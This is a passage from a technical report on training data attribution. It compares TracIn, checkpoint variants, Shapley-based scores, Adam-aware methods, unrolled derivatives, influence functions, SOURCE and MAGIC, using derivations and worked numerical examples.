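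Garima and colleagues tested this approximation on MNIST with a network of 240,000 parameters. For 100 random test images, they compared the estimated change in loss with the actual change at every update and found a Pearson correlation of 0.978. This is strong evidence that the estimate tracks the actual changes, although the correlation could be this high even if the estimate were consistently too large, as it is in the table. In *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) found that the straight-line estimate for GPT-2, a small language model, was generally within 10% of the actual change at a step.

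### Splitting the credit within a batch

Real training steps use a batch of $b$ examples and follow their average gradient. The exact ledger can't divide a step's loss change among them, but the gradient version is a sum with one term per example, so Garima and colleagues give each member its own term:

$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z,q)=\frac{1}{b}\sum_{t:\,z\in B_t}\eta_t\,\nabla L(q,\theta_t)\cdot\nabla L(z,\theta_t)$$

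where $B_t$ is the batch at step $t$. Suppose the first step in the example above had used 10 and −4 together. Their average gradient is −3, so $\theta$ moves from 0 to 0.3 and the query's loss falls by 1.455. TracIn gives 2.5 to the 10 and −1.0 to the −4, a total of 1.5.

Because TracIn splits a batch's total among its members, we can't check individual scores directly. We can compare the total with a measured change in loss, but that change is measured only for the whole batch. The correlation of 0.978 is for batch totals, and it would be the same if the totals were split differently.

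Wang and colleagues justify the split using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's payoff among its members. Each member gets the average change that its arrival causes, taken over every order in which the members could join the group. They apply this rule to the change in the query's loss at every training step and call the sum over the run In-Run Data Shapley.

Under the straight-line approximation, an example adds the same amount whichever other examples are already in the batch. Its Shapley value is therefore exactly its TracIn term, apart from the sign, which is reversed because Wang and colleagues count the change in loss rather than the fall. (They call this first-order score "TracIN-Ideal", a name close to the one Garima and colleagues use for the exact ledger.)

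The exact Shapley values differ slightly because the members of a batch interact. With its weight in the batch unchanged, the 10 lowers the query's loss by 2.375 if it is added first and by 2.475 if it is added after the −4, so its Shapley value is the average, 2.425. The same calculation gives −0.97 for the −4, and the two values add up to exactly 1.455.

In-Run Data Shapley also has a second-order form, which uses the Hessian of the query's loss to correct for these interactions. It is exact in this example because the loss is quadratic. On GPT-2 it reduced the error to below 4%. The correction also lowers the scores of near-copies in the same batch, because each copy leaves less for the others to improve, whereas TracIn scores each copy as if it were the only one.

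### Saving a few checkpoints

Computing TracIn exactly as defined means having the parameters at every step that used the example. That requires either knowing the query during training or replaying the whole run. TracInCP replaces the full path with $k$ saved checkpoints, $\theta_{t_1},\dots,\theta_{t_k}$:

$$\mathrm{TracInCP}(z,q)=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\eta_j\,\nabla L(q,\theta_{t_j})\cdot\nabla L(z,\theta_{t_j})$$

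Garima and colleagues derive this formula by assuming that, between consecutive checkpoints, training visits each example exactly once and the learning rate is constant. They compute the gradients for each visit at the first checkpoint after it. The formula omits the factor $1/b$, where $b$ is the batch size. If $b$ is constant, the omission only rescales the scores.

In the three-step run above, suppose we saved only the final checkpoint, at $\theta=1$. The query's gradient there is −4, and the three examples have gradients of −9, 5 and −4.5. Their TracInCP scores are 3.6, −2.0 and 1.8. The ranking hasn't changed, but the total is now 3.4, well below the actual fall of 4.5 in the query's loss.

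This error is harder to control than the one from the straight-line estimate. A small learning rate keeps each step short, but the parameters can still move far between checkpoints thousands of steps apart. The summation lemma is therefore only roughly true, and only if the assumption about visits holds. TracInCP can still be used without that assumption, but its scores then need not add up to any particular total.

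Using checkpoints also changes what the score means. TracIn depends on when the run used each example, whereas TracInCP evaluates every example at the same checkpoints. Garima and colleagues see this as an improvement in one respect, because another run would use the examples in a different order. They also suggest reading TracInCP as an estimate of what would have happened if training had used the example at each checkpoint. This reading lets us score examples that were never in the training set, although they had no effect on the run.

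For larger image classifiers, Garima and colleagues computed gradients only for the last layer, so their scores include only the part of each loss change that comes from updates to that layer's parameters. Wang and colleagues warn that using only the last layer can bias the scores, citing evidence that different examples have large last-layer effects that cancel one another.

### Which checkpoints matter

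Wang and colleagues also object that TracInCP's results depend heavily on which checkpoints the user selects, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that using only selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate. Experiments by Garima and colleagues support this concern. They computed TracIn at every step for 100 MNIST test images and compared it with TracInCP. A single checkpoint from the middle of training agreed with TracIn better than the last checkpoint did. Adding checkpoints improved the agreement, especially when they came from periods when the loss was falling quickly. The experiment measured only agreement with TracIn, so it doesn't show whether the better checkpoints also predict retraining better.

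Late checkpoints add little because the score multiplies two gradients, and both shrink as the model improves. Under cross-entropy, an example's gradient is roughly proportional to one minus the probability the model gives the correct label. If that probability is 0.6 for both a training image and a query, these factors multiply to 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If it is 0.99 for both, the product is 0.0001, or 1,600 times smaller. A misclassified query keeps a large gradient, but its products with well-fitted training images are still small.

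Learning rates often fall as well, and TracInCP weights each checkpoint by its learning rate. Garima and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, for 270 epochs, or passes through the data, and reduced the learning rate by a factor of 1,000 between epochs 15 and 240. However, they found that weighting every checkpoint equally worked about as well for finding mislabelled images.

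TracInCP with only the final checkpoint is Grad-Dot, and Garima and colleagues warn that it can be noisy. When most gradients are close to zero, much of the ranking depends on small differences. The few training examples that the model still gets wrong have much larger gradients, so they can rank as strong proponents or opponents of many unrelated queries. Garima and colleagues saw this with a text classifier even with six checkpoints, and they removed misclassified examples from the lists they examined.

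The choice of checkpoints also affects which part of the learning process the scores describe. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the checkpoint from epoch 30 was better at revealing mislabelled deer and frogs, while the one from epoch 150 revealed more mislabelled trucks. Garima and colleagues think this is because the network learned the classes at different times. They recommend taking more checkpoints where the loss is falling steadily and quickly, and avoiding the very beginning of training, where it fluctuates.

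### Training with Adam

TracIn's formula assumes SGD, but developers usually train language models with Adam. This optimiser keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square. If $g_t$ is the batch's gradient, the update is

$$m_t=\beta_1 m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)g_t,\qquad v_t=\beta_2 v_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)g_t^2$$

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta_t\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\varepsilon}$$

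where $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ control how quickly the averages forget old gradients and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

Adam divides by $\sqrt{v_t}$, which gives parameters with small gradients much larger steps than under SGD. This can change whether a training example is an opponent or a proponent. Suppose the example has the gradient (1, 0.01), where each entry is typical in size for its parameter, and the query has the gradient (−0.1, 5). Their product is −0.1 + 0.05 = −0.05, so TracIn labels the example an opponent. If we ignore the effect of earlier gradients on $m_t$, Adam rescales the example's gradient to about (1, 1). Its product with the query's gradient is then 4.9, so the step lowers the query's loss and the example is a proponent.

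Earlier gradients also make it harder to attribute a step to the current batch. With the common setting $\beta_1=0.9$, the current batch supplies only a tenth of the weight in $m_t$, so most of the step comes from earlier batches, and the current batch will affect later steps. The squared term also prevents the step from being divided cleanly among the examples in a batch, because the square of their average gradient isn't a sum of separate contributions from each example.

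Garima and colleagues acknowledged that TracIn's derivation needs a different update for other optimisers, but they expected TracInCP to keep the same form and used it on a house-price model trained with Adam. Later researchers have changed the formula. The straight-line estimate holds for any small step, so the natural correction is to replace the training gradient with the step that Adam would take.

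Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, do this to select data for instruction tuning, which trains a language model on examples of instructions and good responses. If $\Gamma(z,\theta)$ is the Adam update for example $z$, before multiplying by the learning rate, their score is

$$\mathrm{Inf}_{\mathrm{Adam}}(z,q)=\sum_j \bar\eta_j\cos\big(\nabla L(q,\theta_j),\,\Gamma(z,\theta_j)\big)$$

where $\bar\eta_j$ is the average learning rate in epoch $j$. The update depends on $m$ and $v$, which depend on earlier training data, but the aim is to choose that data. Xia and colleagues get around this circularity by first training for four epochs on a random sample, 5% of the data in practice, and using the averages from that run. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) describes the result as a first-order approximation of Adam's training dynamics that extends the earlier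 one for SGD.

The cosine is a separate change that corrects for response length. A response's gradient is the average of its tokens' gradients (tokens are the words or word pieces that a language model processes), and it tends to be smaller for longer responses. The ordinary product therefore favours short responses, which made the selected data worse. The cosine removes this bias by comparing only the directions of the two vectors. Because it ignores their sizes, the scores no longer estimate changes in loss and can't add up to the total change. Xia and colleagues found that training on the top-scoring 5% of the data often beat training on all of it. This supports using the scores to choose data, but it doesn't test whether they measure what each example contributed.

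*In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) estimates how much each example changes the loss through Adam's update, treating the stored averages as fixed at each step. To test the estimates, Ding, Zhang and colleagues carried out individual Adam updates and measured the changes directly. Within one run, the estimates had a correlation of 0.999 with the measured changes, compared with 0.84 for scores that assumed SGD. The high correlation is unsurprising because the formula approximates the same one-step effect that the test measures.

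It's unclear how much accuracy the SGD formula loses when the model was trained with Adam. Ding and colleagues report a correlation of 0.11 with the true contributions under Adam in their abstract, but both 0.11 and 0.74 in their introduction. They also made queries from training passages and tested whether the scores could identify the source. When the query repeated part of the passage exactly, the source ranked 166th on average out of about 1,000 with the SGD scores, and between third and fourth with the Adam scores. But Wang and colleagues, who also used SGD as a stand-in for Adam, found that their scores ranked the source first out of about 320,000 in the same kind of test, so the choice of optimiser can't explain the difference by itself.

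Ding and colleagues argue that an example's value depends on the optimiser. They estimated Shapley values by retraining on many subsets, once with SGD and once with Adam, and found a correlation of only 0.06 between the two sets. Some of this disagreement could be noise, since Wang and colleagues point out that retraining-based Shapley values can vary considerably between runs of the same algorithm.

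### Other sums along a path

A similar sum appears in a theoretical result about what trained networks compute. A kernel machine is a model that makes a prediction by comparing the input with every training example and adding up the weighted similarities. Domingos, in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020), shows that gradient descent leads to a model of roughly this kind, whatever the network's architecture. The measure of similarity is the path kernel:

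$$K(x,x')=\int_0^T \nabla f(x,\theta_t)\cdot\nabla f(x',\theta_t)\,dt$$

Here $f$ is the network's output, and the integral follows the parameters through training with infinitely small steps. To derive the result, we write the rate of change of the output for an input $x$ as its gradient times the movement of the parameters. That movement is a sum over the training examples, so the output splits into the same sum:

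$$f(x,\theta_T)=f(x,\theta_0)-\sum_i\int_0^T\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial f(x_i,\theta_t)}\,\nabla f(x,\theta_t)\cdot\nabla f(x_i,\theta_t)\,dt$$

The model is only approximately a kernel machine because the weight on each training example is an average that depends on the input $x$. An ordinary kernel machine uses the same weights for every input.

TracIn measures effects on the query's loss instead of its output. Multiplying the expression inside the integral by the derivative of the query's loss with respect to its output gives a continuous version of TracIn, apart from the sign. The contributions then add up exactly, because infinitely small steps have no curvature error. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) extends the theorem to learning rates that change during training. The learning rate weights the expression inside the integral, just as $\eta_t$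 weights the terms in TracIn's sum.

*Integrated Influence* (Yang, Gu and Sun, 2025) uses a path between datasets. It starts from a baseline dataset with the same inputs as the real one but different labels, chosen to remove the information in the original labels, and gradually changes those labels to the real ones. Each point on this path corresponds to a model trained to its optimum on the labels at that stage, whereas most points on TracIn's path are partly trained models.

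At each point, Yang and colleagues use the inverse Hessian, as in an influence function, to calculate how a small change in one example's label would move the optimum and affect the query's loss. They integrate these effects along the path to get each example's contribution. The contributions add up to the difference in the query's loss between the model trained on the real labels and the one trained on the baseline. In practice, Yang and colleagues approximate the integral with a few intermediate datasets.

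Yang and colleagues show that the ordinary influence function is a special case with a single step. For squared error, the influence function's implied baseline replaces each label with the trained model's prediction. A perfectly fitted example already has that label, so it scores zero. A baseline with different labels can give the same example a nonzero score for what the model learned from it.

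## How are the two scores related mathematically?

Both TracIn and the influence function follow from the unrolled derivative, which is the derivative of the final model with respect to an example's weight, taken through every step of training. TracIn leaves out how later steps alter the effects of earlier ones. The influence function includes this, but requires assuming that training converged and that only the curvature at the end matters.

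### Differentiating through training

Suppose example $z$ has weight $1+\epsilon$ in every step that uses it. With one example per step, those steps become

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t(1+\epsilon)\nabla L(z,\theta_t)$$

and the other steps keep their usual form. Changing $\epsilon$ has a direct effect, because it alters the size of the steps on $z$. It also affects every later step, because that step now starts from different parameters and has a different gradient.

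Let $u_t$ be the estimated change in $\theta_t$ from removing $z$, which is $-d\theta_t/d\epsilon$ at $\epsilon=0$. Differentiating the updates gives a rule for carrying this shift forward:

$$u_{t+1} = (I-\eta_t H_t)\,u_t + \eta_t\nabla L(z,\theta_t)$$

Here $H_t$ is the Hessian of the loss on the example used at step $t$, and the last term appears only if that example is $z$. Training starts from the same parameters whatever the weight, so $u_0=0$.

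Each later step multiplies an existing parameter shift $u$ by about $I-\eta_tH_t$, because the shift changes the gradient by about $H_tu$ and the update subtracts $\eta_t$ times that change. With a learning rate of 0.1, a step removes a tenth of the shift in a direction with curvature 1, leaves it unchanged in a flat direction, and increases it in a direction with negative curvature.

Applying the rule from the first step to the last gives

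$$u_T=\sum_{t:\,z_t=z}\eta_t\,(I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta_{t+1}H_{t+1})\,\nabla L(z,\theta_t)$$

Each use of $z$ contributes one shift, multiplied by one factor for every later step. The product of $u_T$ with the query's final gradient estimates how much the query's loss would rise without $z$:

$$\mathrm{Unrolled}(z,q)=\nabla L(q,\theta_T)^\top u_T$$

With batches, we divide each training gradient by the batch size and let $H_t$ be the average Hessian over the batch.

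In 2019, Hara, Nitanda and Maehara published SGD-Influence, an early attribution method of this kind that works backwards from the final parameters through the training steps. For larger models they considered unrolling only the last epoch, but Bae and colleagues point out that this can't show the effect of removing an example from early in training.

### Two changes that give TracIn

To get from the unrolled derivative to TracIn, we first drop the factors $I-\eta H$, as though later steps left every shift alone. This gives

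$$\sum_{t:\,z_t=z}\eta_t\,\nabla L(q,\theta_T)\cdot\nabla L(z,\theta_t)$$

HYDRA, a 2021 method, makes this simplification by setting the Hessians to zero. If we then replace the query's final gradient, $\nabla L(q,\theta_T)$, with its gradient at each step, $\nabla L(q,\theta_t)$, we get TracIn.

The earlier three-step run on the numbers 10, −4 and 5.5 shows the size of each change. The query's final gradient is −4. The curvature is 1 everywhere and the learning rate is 0.1, so each later step multiplies a shift by 0.9. The last column comes from repeating the run with one step left out.

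| Example | Later steps | Unrolled derivative | Factors dropped | TracIn | Actual rise in query's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 3.24 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 3.57 |
| −4 | 1 | −1.80 | −2.00 | −2.00 | −1.70 |
| 5.5 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.25 | 2.13 |

Removing the step on 10 lowers the parameter by 1 at first, but by only 0.81 at the end, because the two remaining steps pull it part of the way back. TracIn counts the full shift. It also uses the query's gradient from the start of the run, when the query's loss was higher. Both differences raise TracIn's score for the 10. In this run the unrolled derivative predicts every change in the parameter exactly, and its error comes from the curvature of the query's loss.

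The two changes amount to a single substitution. The unrolled derivative multiplies each step on $z$ by the derivative of the query's *final* loss with respect to the parameters just after that step. TracIn instead uses the gradient of the query's *current* loss. That gradient is the right one for adding up the changes in loss during training, but predicting the effect of removing $z$ requires following each step's effect to the end of training.

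### Long training and constant curvature

The influence function comes from the same formula if training is long and the curvature is constant. Suppose every step uses the whole training set, so that $z$ supplies $1/N$ of each gradient, and let $H$ and the learning rate $\eta$ stay fixed. Counting backwards from the last step, the shift is

$$u_T=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\eta\,(I-\eta H)^k\,\nabla L(z,\theta_{T-1-k})$$

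If every curvature is positive and the learning rate is small enough for training to converge, the powers of $I-\eta H$ shrink towards zero. Shifts from early steps therefore disappear, however large $z$'s gradient was at the time. The steps that still count are the late ones, when the parameters are already close to the optimum $\theta^*$ and $z$'s gradient is close to $\nabla L(z,\theta^*)$. We can then take the gradient out of the sum, which leaves a geometric series:

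$$\eta\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}(I-\eta H)^k=H^{-1}$$

The shift becomes $\frac{1}{N}H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^*)$, and multiplying it by the query's gradient gives the influence function. Under these conditions, the final parameters don't depend on when training used an example, so an influence function needs only the final model. $H^{-1}$ is the accumulated effect of infinitely many steps that each add a small shift and partly undo the earlier shifts.

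LiSSA is based on the same series. Each iteration adds a term, so running $J$ iterations is like unrolling $J$ steps of training with the gradients and curvature frozen at their final values.

### The weight on each direction

The scores are easiest to compare along the eigenvectors of the Hessian. Suppose the curvature and both gradients stay constant for $T$ steps at learning rate $r$. If $a_j$ and $b_j$ are the components of the query's and the training example's gradients along eigenvector $j$, which has curvature $s_j$, then every score has the form

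$$\sum_j w(s_j)\,a_j\,b_j$$

The scores differ only in the weight $w$. The table leaves out the common factor $1/N$.

| Score | Weight on a direction of curvature $s$ |
|---|---|
| TracIn | $rT$ |
| Influence function | $1/s$ |
| Influence function with damping $\lambda$ | $1/(s+\lambda)$ |
| Unrolled derivative | $\big(1-(1-rs)^T\big)/s$ |

TracIn gives every direction the same weight. In the unrolled derivative, the weight depends on whether training has had time to settle in that direction. If $rTs$ is much smaller than 1, later steps have barely reduced the shifts, and the weight is close to $rT$, as in TracIn. If $rTs$ is much larger than 1, new shifts balance the decay of old ones, and the weight is close to $1/s$, as in the influence function. The weight changes from one form to the other around $s=1/(rT)$.

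Suppose a model trains for 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, and its loss has curvature 1 in the first (steep) direction and 0.01 in the second (flat) direction. The query's gradient is (1, 1). Example A's gradient is (1, 0), entirely in the steep direction, and example B's is (0, 0.5), entirely in the flat one.

| Score | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 10 | 5 |
| Influence function, no damping | 1 | 50 |
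| Unrolled derivative | 1.00 | 4.76 |
| Influence function, damping 0.1 | 0.91 | 4.55 |

TracIn ranks A above B, and the other three scores rank B above A. TracIn makes A's score ten times too high because it adds up 100 shifts in the steep direction at full size, although each shift shrinks by a tenth at every later step. The undamped influence function makes B's score more than ten times too high because it treats training as having converged in the flat direction, which would take thousands of steps. Damping of 0.1 corrects most of this error and hardly changes A's score.

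With more steps, the unrolled derivative moves from TracIn's ranking to the influence function's:

| Steps | Unrolled: A | Unrolled: B | TracIn: A | TracIn: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 4.76 | 10 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 31.6 | 100 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 50.0 | 1,000 | 500 |

B overtakes A at step 17. TracIn's scores keep growing because this example holds the gradients constant. In a real run, the gradients usually shrink as the model fits the data, so the sum levels off. Even then, TracIn has no term that reduces the credit for early steps in steep directions.

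### When the scores agree

TracIn is close to the unrolled derivative when $rTs$ is small in every direction where both gradients have sizeable components, and when the query's gradient changes little during the run. Short fine-tuning runs with a low learning rate come closest to meeting these conditions. The influence function is close to the unrolled derivative when $rTs$ is large in all of those directions and the model has nearly converged.

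TracIn and the influence function can also agree, at least on how they rank the examples. This happens if all the directions that matter have about the same curvature, because dividing by $s$ then rescales every score by about the same factor. The gradients must also keep roughly the same directions throughout training, since TracIn uses gradients from the whole training path and the influence function uses only those at the end.

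Heavy damping has a similar effect, because it turns the influence function into a rescaled Grad-Dot. In the example above, any damping above 0.98 puts A ahead of B. The influence function then agrees with TracIn because the damping has removed the curvature information that set it apart, so the agreement doesn't make either score more accurate.

Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, derive both Grad-Dot and the damped influence function as approximations to a different target, which is the difference in effect on the query between training the finished model further on all the data and doing so without $z$. They expand the training loss around the final parameters and add the penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert^2$ on the parameter change $\Delta\theta$. A linear expansion gives Grad-Dot divided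 by $\lambda$. Including curvature gives the damped influence function if the model has converged.

If the model hasn't converged, their formula has an extra term. It replaces $\nabla L(z,\theta_T)$ with

$$\nabla L(z,\theta_T)+\nabla^2L(z,\theta_T)\,\Delta\theta$$

where $\Delta\theta$ is now the change that further training on all the data would cause. To a first approximation, this is $z$'s gradient at the point where that training would end. The usual influence function ignores the difference.

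Wei and colleagues found that plain gradient products, which leave out curvature, sometimes approximated further training well at first but became less accurate as it continued. This fits the analysis of weights, in which a plain product works only while $rTs$ is small. Influence functions were more stable but never as accurate as the plain products were at their best, which the analysis doesn't predict. Part of the gap may come from the choice of damping or from errors in the approximate inverse.

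### SOURCE divides the run into segments

Computing the unrolled derivative directly requires going through every training step. SOURCE (Bae et al., 2024) instead divides the run into a few segments and treats the curvature and gradients within each segment as constant on average. It needs only a handful of checkpoints, but it takes more compute than an influence function computed at the end of training.

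For segment $\ell$, let $K_\ell$ be the number of steps, $\bar\eta_\ell$ the average learning rate, $\bar H_\ell$ the average Hessian and $\bar g_\ell$ the average gradient of $z$. SOURCE uses two quantities for each segment:

$$\bar S_\ell=\exp(-\bar\eta_\ell K_\ell\bar H_\ell),\qquad \bar r_\ell=(I-\bar S_\ell)\,\bar H_\ell^{-1}\,\bar g_\ell$$

The matrix $\bar S_\ell$ gives the fraction of an earlier shift that survives the segment in each direction. It replaces the product of $K_\ell$ factors, using the approximation $(1-x)^K\approx e^{-Kx}$ for small $x$. The vector $\bar r_\ell$ is the shift that $z$ causes within the segment and that remains at its end. To get the score, we multiply each segment's shift by the survival matrices of all the later segments, and add up the results:

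$$\mathrm{SOURCE}(z,q)=\frac{1}{N}\nabla L(q,\theta_T)^\top\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\bar S_L\cdots\bar S_{\ell+1}\,\bar r_\ell$$

We can illustrate this by splitting the 100 steps of the worked example in half. Over 50 steps, $\bar S$ is $e^{-5}$, or 0.007, in the steep direction and $e^{-0.05}$, or 0.951, in the flat one.

| Example and score | First 50 steps | Last 50 steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, SOURCE | 0.007 | 0.993 | 1.00 |
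| B, SOURCE | 2.32 | 2.44 | 4.76 |
| A, TracIn | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| B, TracIn | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |

By the end of the run, nearly all the effect of using A in the first half is gone, but most of B's remains. TracIn gives both halves equal credit. The totals for SOURCE match the unrolled derivative to two decimal places because the curvature is constant here. In a network the curvature changes, and shorter segments follow it more closely but require more computation.

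Segments can also represent stages of training on different datasets. For an example used only in the first of two stages, SOURCE multiplies the shift from that stage, $\bar r_1$, by $\bar S_2$, which accounts for what the second stage erases and has no equivalent in an ordinary influence function.

SOURCE estimates an average over the random selection of batches, so it doesn't require a record of which steps used $z$. The derivation assumes that the Hessians and gradients at different steps are statistically independent. This isn't quite true, because each step starts where the last one ended, and Bae and colleagues acknowledge neglecting the resulting correlations. In practice, SOURCE estimates the averages from the checkpoints in each segment and replaces the Hessian with EK-FAC, a layer-by-layer approximation of the Gauss-Newton matrix. EK-FAC provides eigenvalues directly, which makes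 the matrix exponential easy to compute.

### What the segments reveal about damping

With a single segment, SOURCE gives a direction of curvature $s$ the weight

$$\frac{1-e^{-\bar\eta Ks}}{s}$$

With one segment, SOURCE's weight approaches $\bar\eta K$ in flat directions and $1/s$ in steep ones. The damped weight $1/(s+\lambda)$ has the same two limits if $\lambda=1/(\bar\eta K)$. In between, the damped weight is lower by at most about 23%. SOURCE with one segment is therefore approximately an influence function that uses average gradients and curvature, and sets the damping by the length of training instead of by trial and error.

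Damping acts as a penalty on parameter changes in the PBRF, but here it represents a limited amount of training. Damping of 0.1 corresponds to $\bar\eta K=10$, the 100 steps of the worked example, and damping of 10 corresponds to a single step at the same learning rate. A researcher who raises the damping to stabilise the inverse is therefore also, in effect, estimating the influence for a shorter run.

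Computing the inverse iteratively can add damping by accident. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows that stopping a LiSSA-style series after $J$ iterations with step size $\alpha$ has about the same effect as increasing the damping by $1/(\alpha J)$. With $\alpha=0.01$ and 1,000 iterations, the extra damping is 0.1, which can be far more than the user intended.

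They also tested whether the flat directions matter in networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They restricted the scores to directions above a curvature threshold and measured the LDS for thresholds from 0.1 down to 0.00001. Leaving out the flatter directions lowered the LDS substantially. The LDS also kept rising during the calculation after the steepest directions had converged, while the flatter ones were still converging. These results are evidence against Schioppa and colleagues' recommendation to fix unstable inverses by keeping only the most strongly curved directions. The results also suggest that the differences in weight between TracIn and the influence function affect real predictions, since those differences are largest when some directions are much flatter than others.

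### MAGIC differentiates one run exactly

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, compute the unrolled derivative without approximating the curvature or dividing the run into segments. They fix every random choice, including the starting parameters and the order of the data, so that the final model depends only on the weights of the training examples. The query's loss is then an ordinary function of those weights, and MAGIC computes its derivative with respect to all of them. (They call this derivative the influence function, a name that this report keeps for the score with the inverse Hessian.)

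MAGIC starts at the end of training and works backwards. Let $\Delta_t$ be the derivative of the query's final loss with respect to the parameters at step $t$. At the end it is the query's gradient, $\Delta_T=\nabla L(q,\theta_T)$. For SGD with one example per step, each earlier value is

$$\Delta_t=(I-\eta_tH_t)\,\Delta_{t+1}$$

The example used at step $t$ contributes $\eta_t\,\Delta_{t+1}\cdot\nabla L(z_t,\theta_t)$, with the sign chosen so that helpful examples get positive scores. In the three-step run, $\Delta$ is −4 at the end, −3.6 one step earlier and −3.24 two steps earlier. Multiplying these values by the learning rate and by the respective gradients for the examples 5.5, −4 and 10 gives 2.00, −1.80 and 3.24, the unrolled scores in the earlier table.

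One backward pass gives the scores of all the training examples for one query, and each new query needs another pass. The pass requires the parameters at every step in reverse order. The REPLAY algorithm supplies them by saving a few states and recomputing the rest.

The same procedure works for Adam. Ilyas and Engstrom treat the optimiser's two running averages as part of the model's state, along with the parameters, and differentiate through all three. This accounts for how an example affects later steps through the averages, an effect that one-step corrections to TracIn leave out.

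The derivative is useful only if the final model responds smoothly to changes in the training examples' weights. If doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles the effect on the query, a linear prediction works well. But with many standard training procedures, small changes in weight can have erratic effects, so Ilyas and Engstrom use modified procedures. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, although the scores then omit the effects of data used in those steps.

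Even an exact derivative describes only the effect of small changes in a training example's weight, but removing the example reduces its weight to zero. MAGIC's predictions are nearly perfect when 1% of the data is removed and less accurate at 20%. Ilyas and Engstrom attribute this drop to curvature in the relationship between the example weights and the loss.

The unrolled derivative is a common reference point for the two methods, but it can also miss the effect of removing a single example. In the earlier two-parameter model, retraining without example V raises the query's loss by 0.5, and both the influence function and the unrolled derivative miss this rise. After 100 steps on V at a learning rate of 0.1, the model fits V almost perfectly. A slightly lower weight on V would have led to nearly the same result, so the derivative is practically zero. TracIn gives V a score of 0.53 because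 it adds up the improvements from the steps on V as they happened. Its forecast is better in this case, even though it treats curvature more crudely.

### Influence functions as a limit over random runs

The earlier derivation of the influence function from a long training run assumed constant positive curvature, which implies a single optimum. Mlodozeniec and colleagues show that a similar limit holds for networks with many optima. They treat the final model as a random draw and ask how removing an example changes the distribution of models that training could produce. They call this distributional training data attribution.

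Their method follows the parameters $\theta_t$ and the shift $u_t$ together through a random run, using the recursive rule for $u_t$ given above. In the continuous-time version of that rule, a direction with curvature $s$ and a training gradient $g$ obeys

$$\frac{du}{dt}=-su+g$$

where $t$ now measures the accumulated learning rate and we again leave out the factor $1/N$. Near the end of a run that settles at a local minimum, $s$ and $g$ are almost constant. If $s$ is positive, the shift converges to $g/s$, the influence function's value. If $s$ is zero, the shift grows without limit unless $g$ is also zero, in which case it keeps whatever value it had. At a saddle point, where some curvatures are negative, the shift in those directions grows exponentially.

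Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a version of this for SGD. When a run converges to a local minimum, the shift approaches the influence function at that minimum, plus a component in the flat directions that depends on the run's history. The influence function uses the pseudoinverse of the Hessian, which inverts the nonzero curvatures and leaves out the flat directions. The theorem doesn't require a convex loss or a unique optimum.

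It does need other conditions. The learning rate has to fall fast enough for the noise to die out, but slowly enough that its sum over all steps is infinite. The nonzero curvatures at the minima can't be arbitrarily close to zero. At each minimum, the gradient of the example being removed must have no component in the flat directions, or the shift would grow forever. Training without noise that starts near the set of minima must converge to it quickly enough. A network that stops training early may be far from this limit, particularly in directions with very small curvature.

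They tested the result on a small network that predicts the strength of concrete from its ingredients. Late in training, the changes predicted by the influence function and by the unrolled derivative had a correlation of about 0.9. The agreement was better at lower learning rates, as expected from the theory. The query's gradient had only a tiny component in the flat directions, so the part of the shift that the influence function leaves out hardly affected the predictions. These results are encouraging, but they come from one small regression task.

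If the limit is a good approximation, we can estimate the distribution of models retrained without $z$ without retraining any. We train several models on the full dataset, then add $\frac{1}{N}$ times the influence-function shift to the parameters of each. The results are approximate samples from that distribution. No model has to move to a different optimum, because the original sample already includes the different optima.

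In a second theorem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues model the randomness differently. They assume that the probability of ending at parameters $\theta$ is proportional to $e^{-\beta J(\theta)}$, where $J$ is the average training loss. This Boltzmann distribution is the limit of a version of SGD with added noise. As $\beta$ increases, the distribution concentrates on the parameters with the lowest loss. In that limit, moving each model by its influence-function shift is the best small adjustment for matching the distribution that results from slightly reweighting $z$. But the theorem assumes that $z$'s loss is the same at all the lowest-loss parameters, so it excludes cases where reweighting $z$ would make training favour some optima over others.

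### Averaging over runs or explaining one

Under the distributional approach, an example's influence can be defined as the effect of removing it on the average output for a query, on the variance between runs, or on the whole distribution of outputs. In a small curve-fitting task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that these measures ranked different points highest. Removing one point changed the average prediction most, while removing another changed the average modestly but made the predictions vary much more between runs. The LDS would not detect this change in variance because it compares scores with average outputs.

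MAGIC fixes the randomness in training, but Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue for keeping it. In a longer version of their paper, they point out that a fixed seed doesn't guarantee a similar run after an example is removed. Training can be chaotic, so a small change can send the parameters to a different region. Deleting an example can also move all the later ones to different batches.

In one experiment, researchers deleted 5,000 images from CIFAR-10 and retrained an image classifier. Choosing the images by their average influence scores over ten models improved accuracy more than choosing them separately for each model, even though every model was retrained with its original seed. This suggests that, at least in ordinary training, influence functions describe the average effect of data better than its effect on one run.

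MAGIC's accurate predictions for single runs don't contradict this. Ilyas and Engstrom use training procedures modified to respond smoothly, and remove an example by setting its weight to zero, which leaves the other examples in their original batches. They also note that averaging exact scores over many seeds would answer the distributional question, but an accurate average wouldn't show what an example did in any one run.

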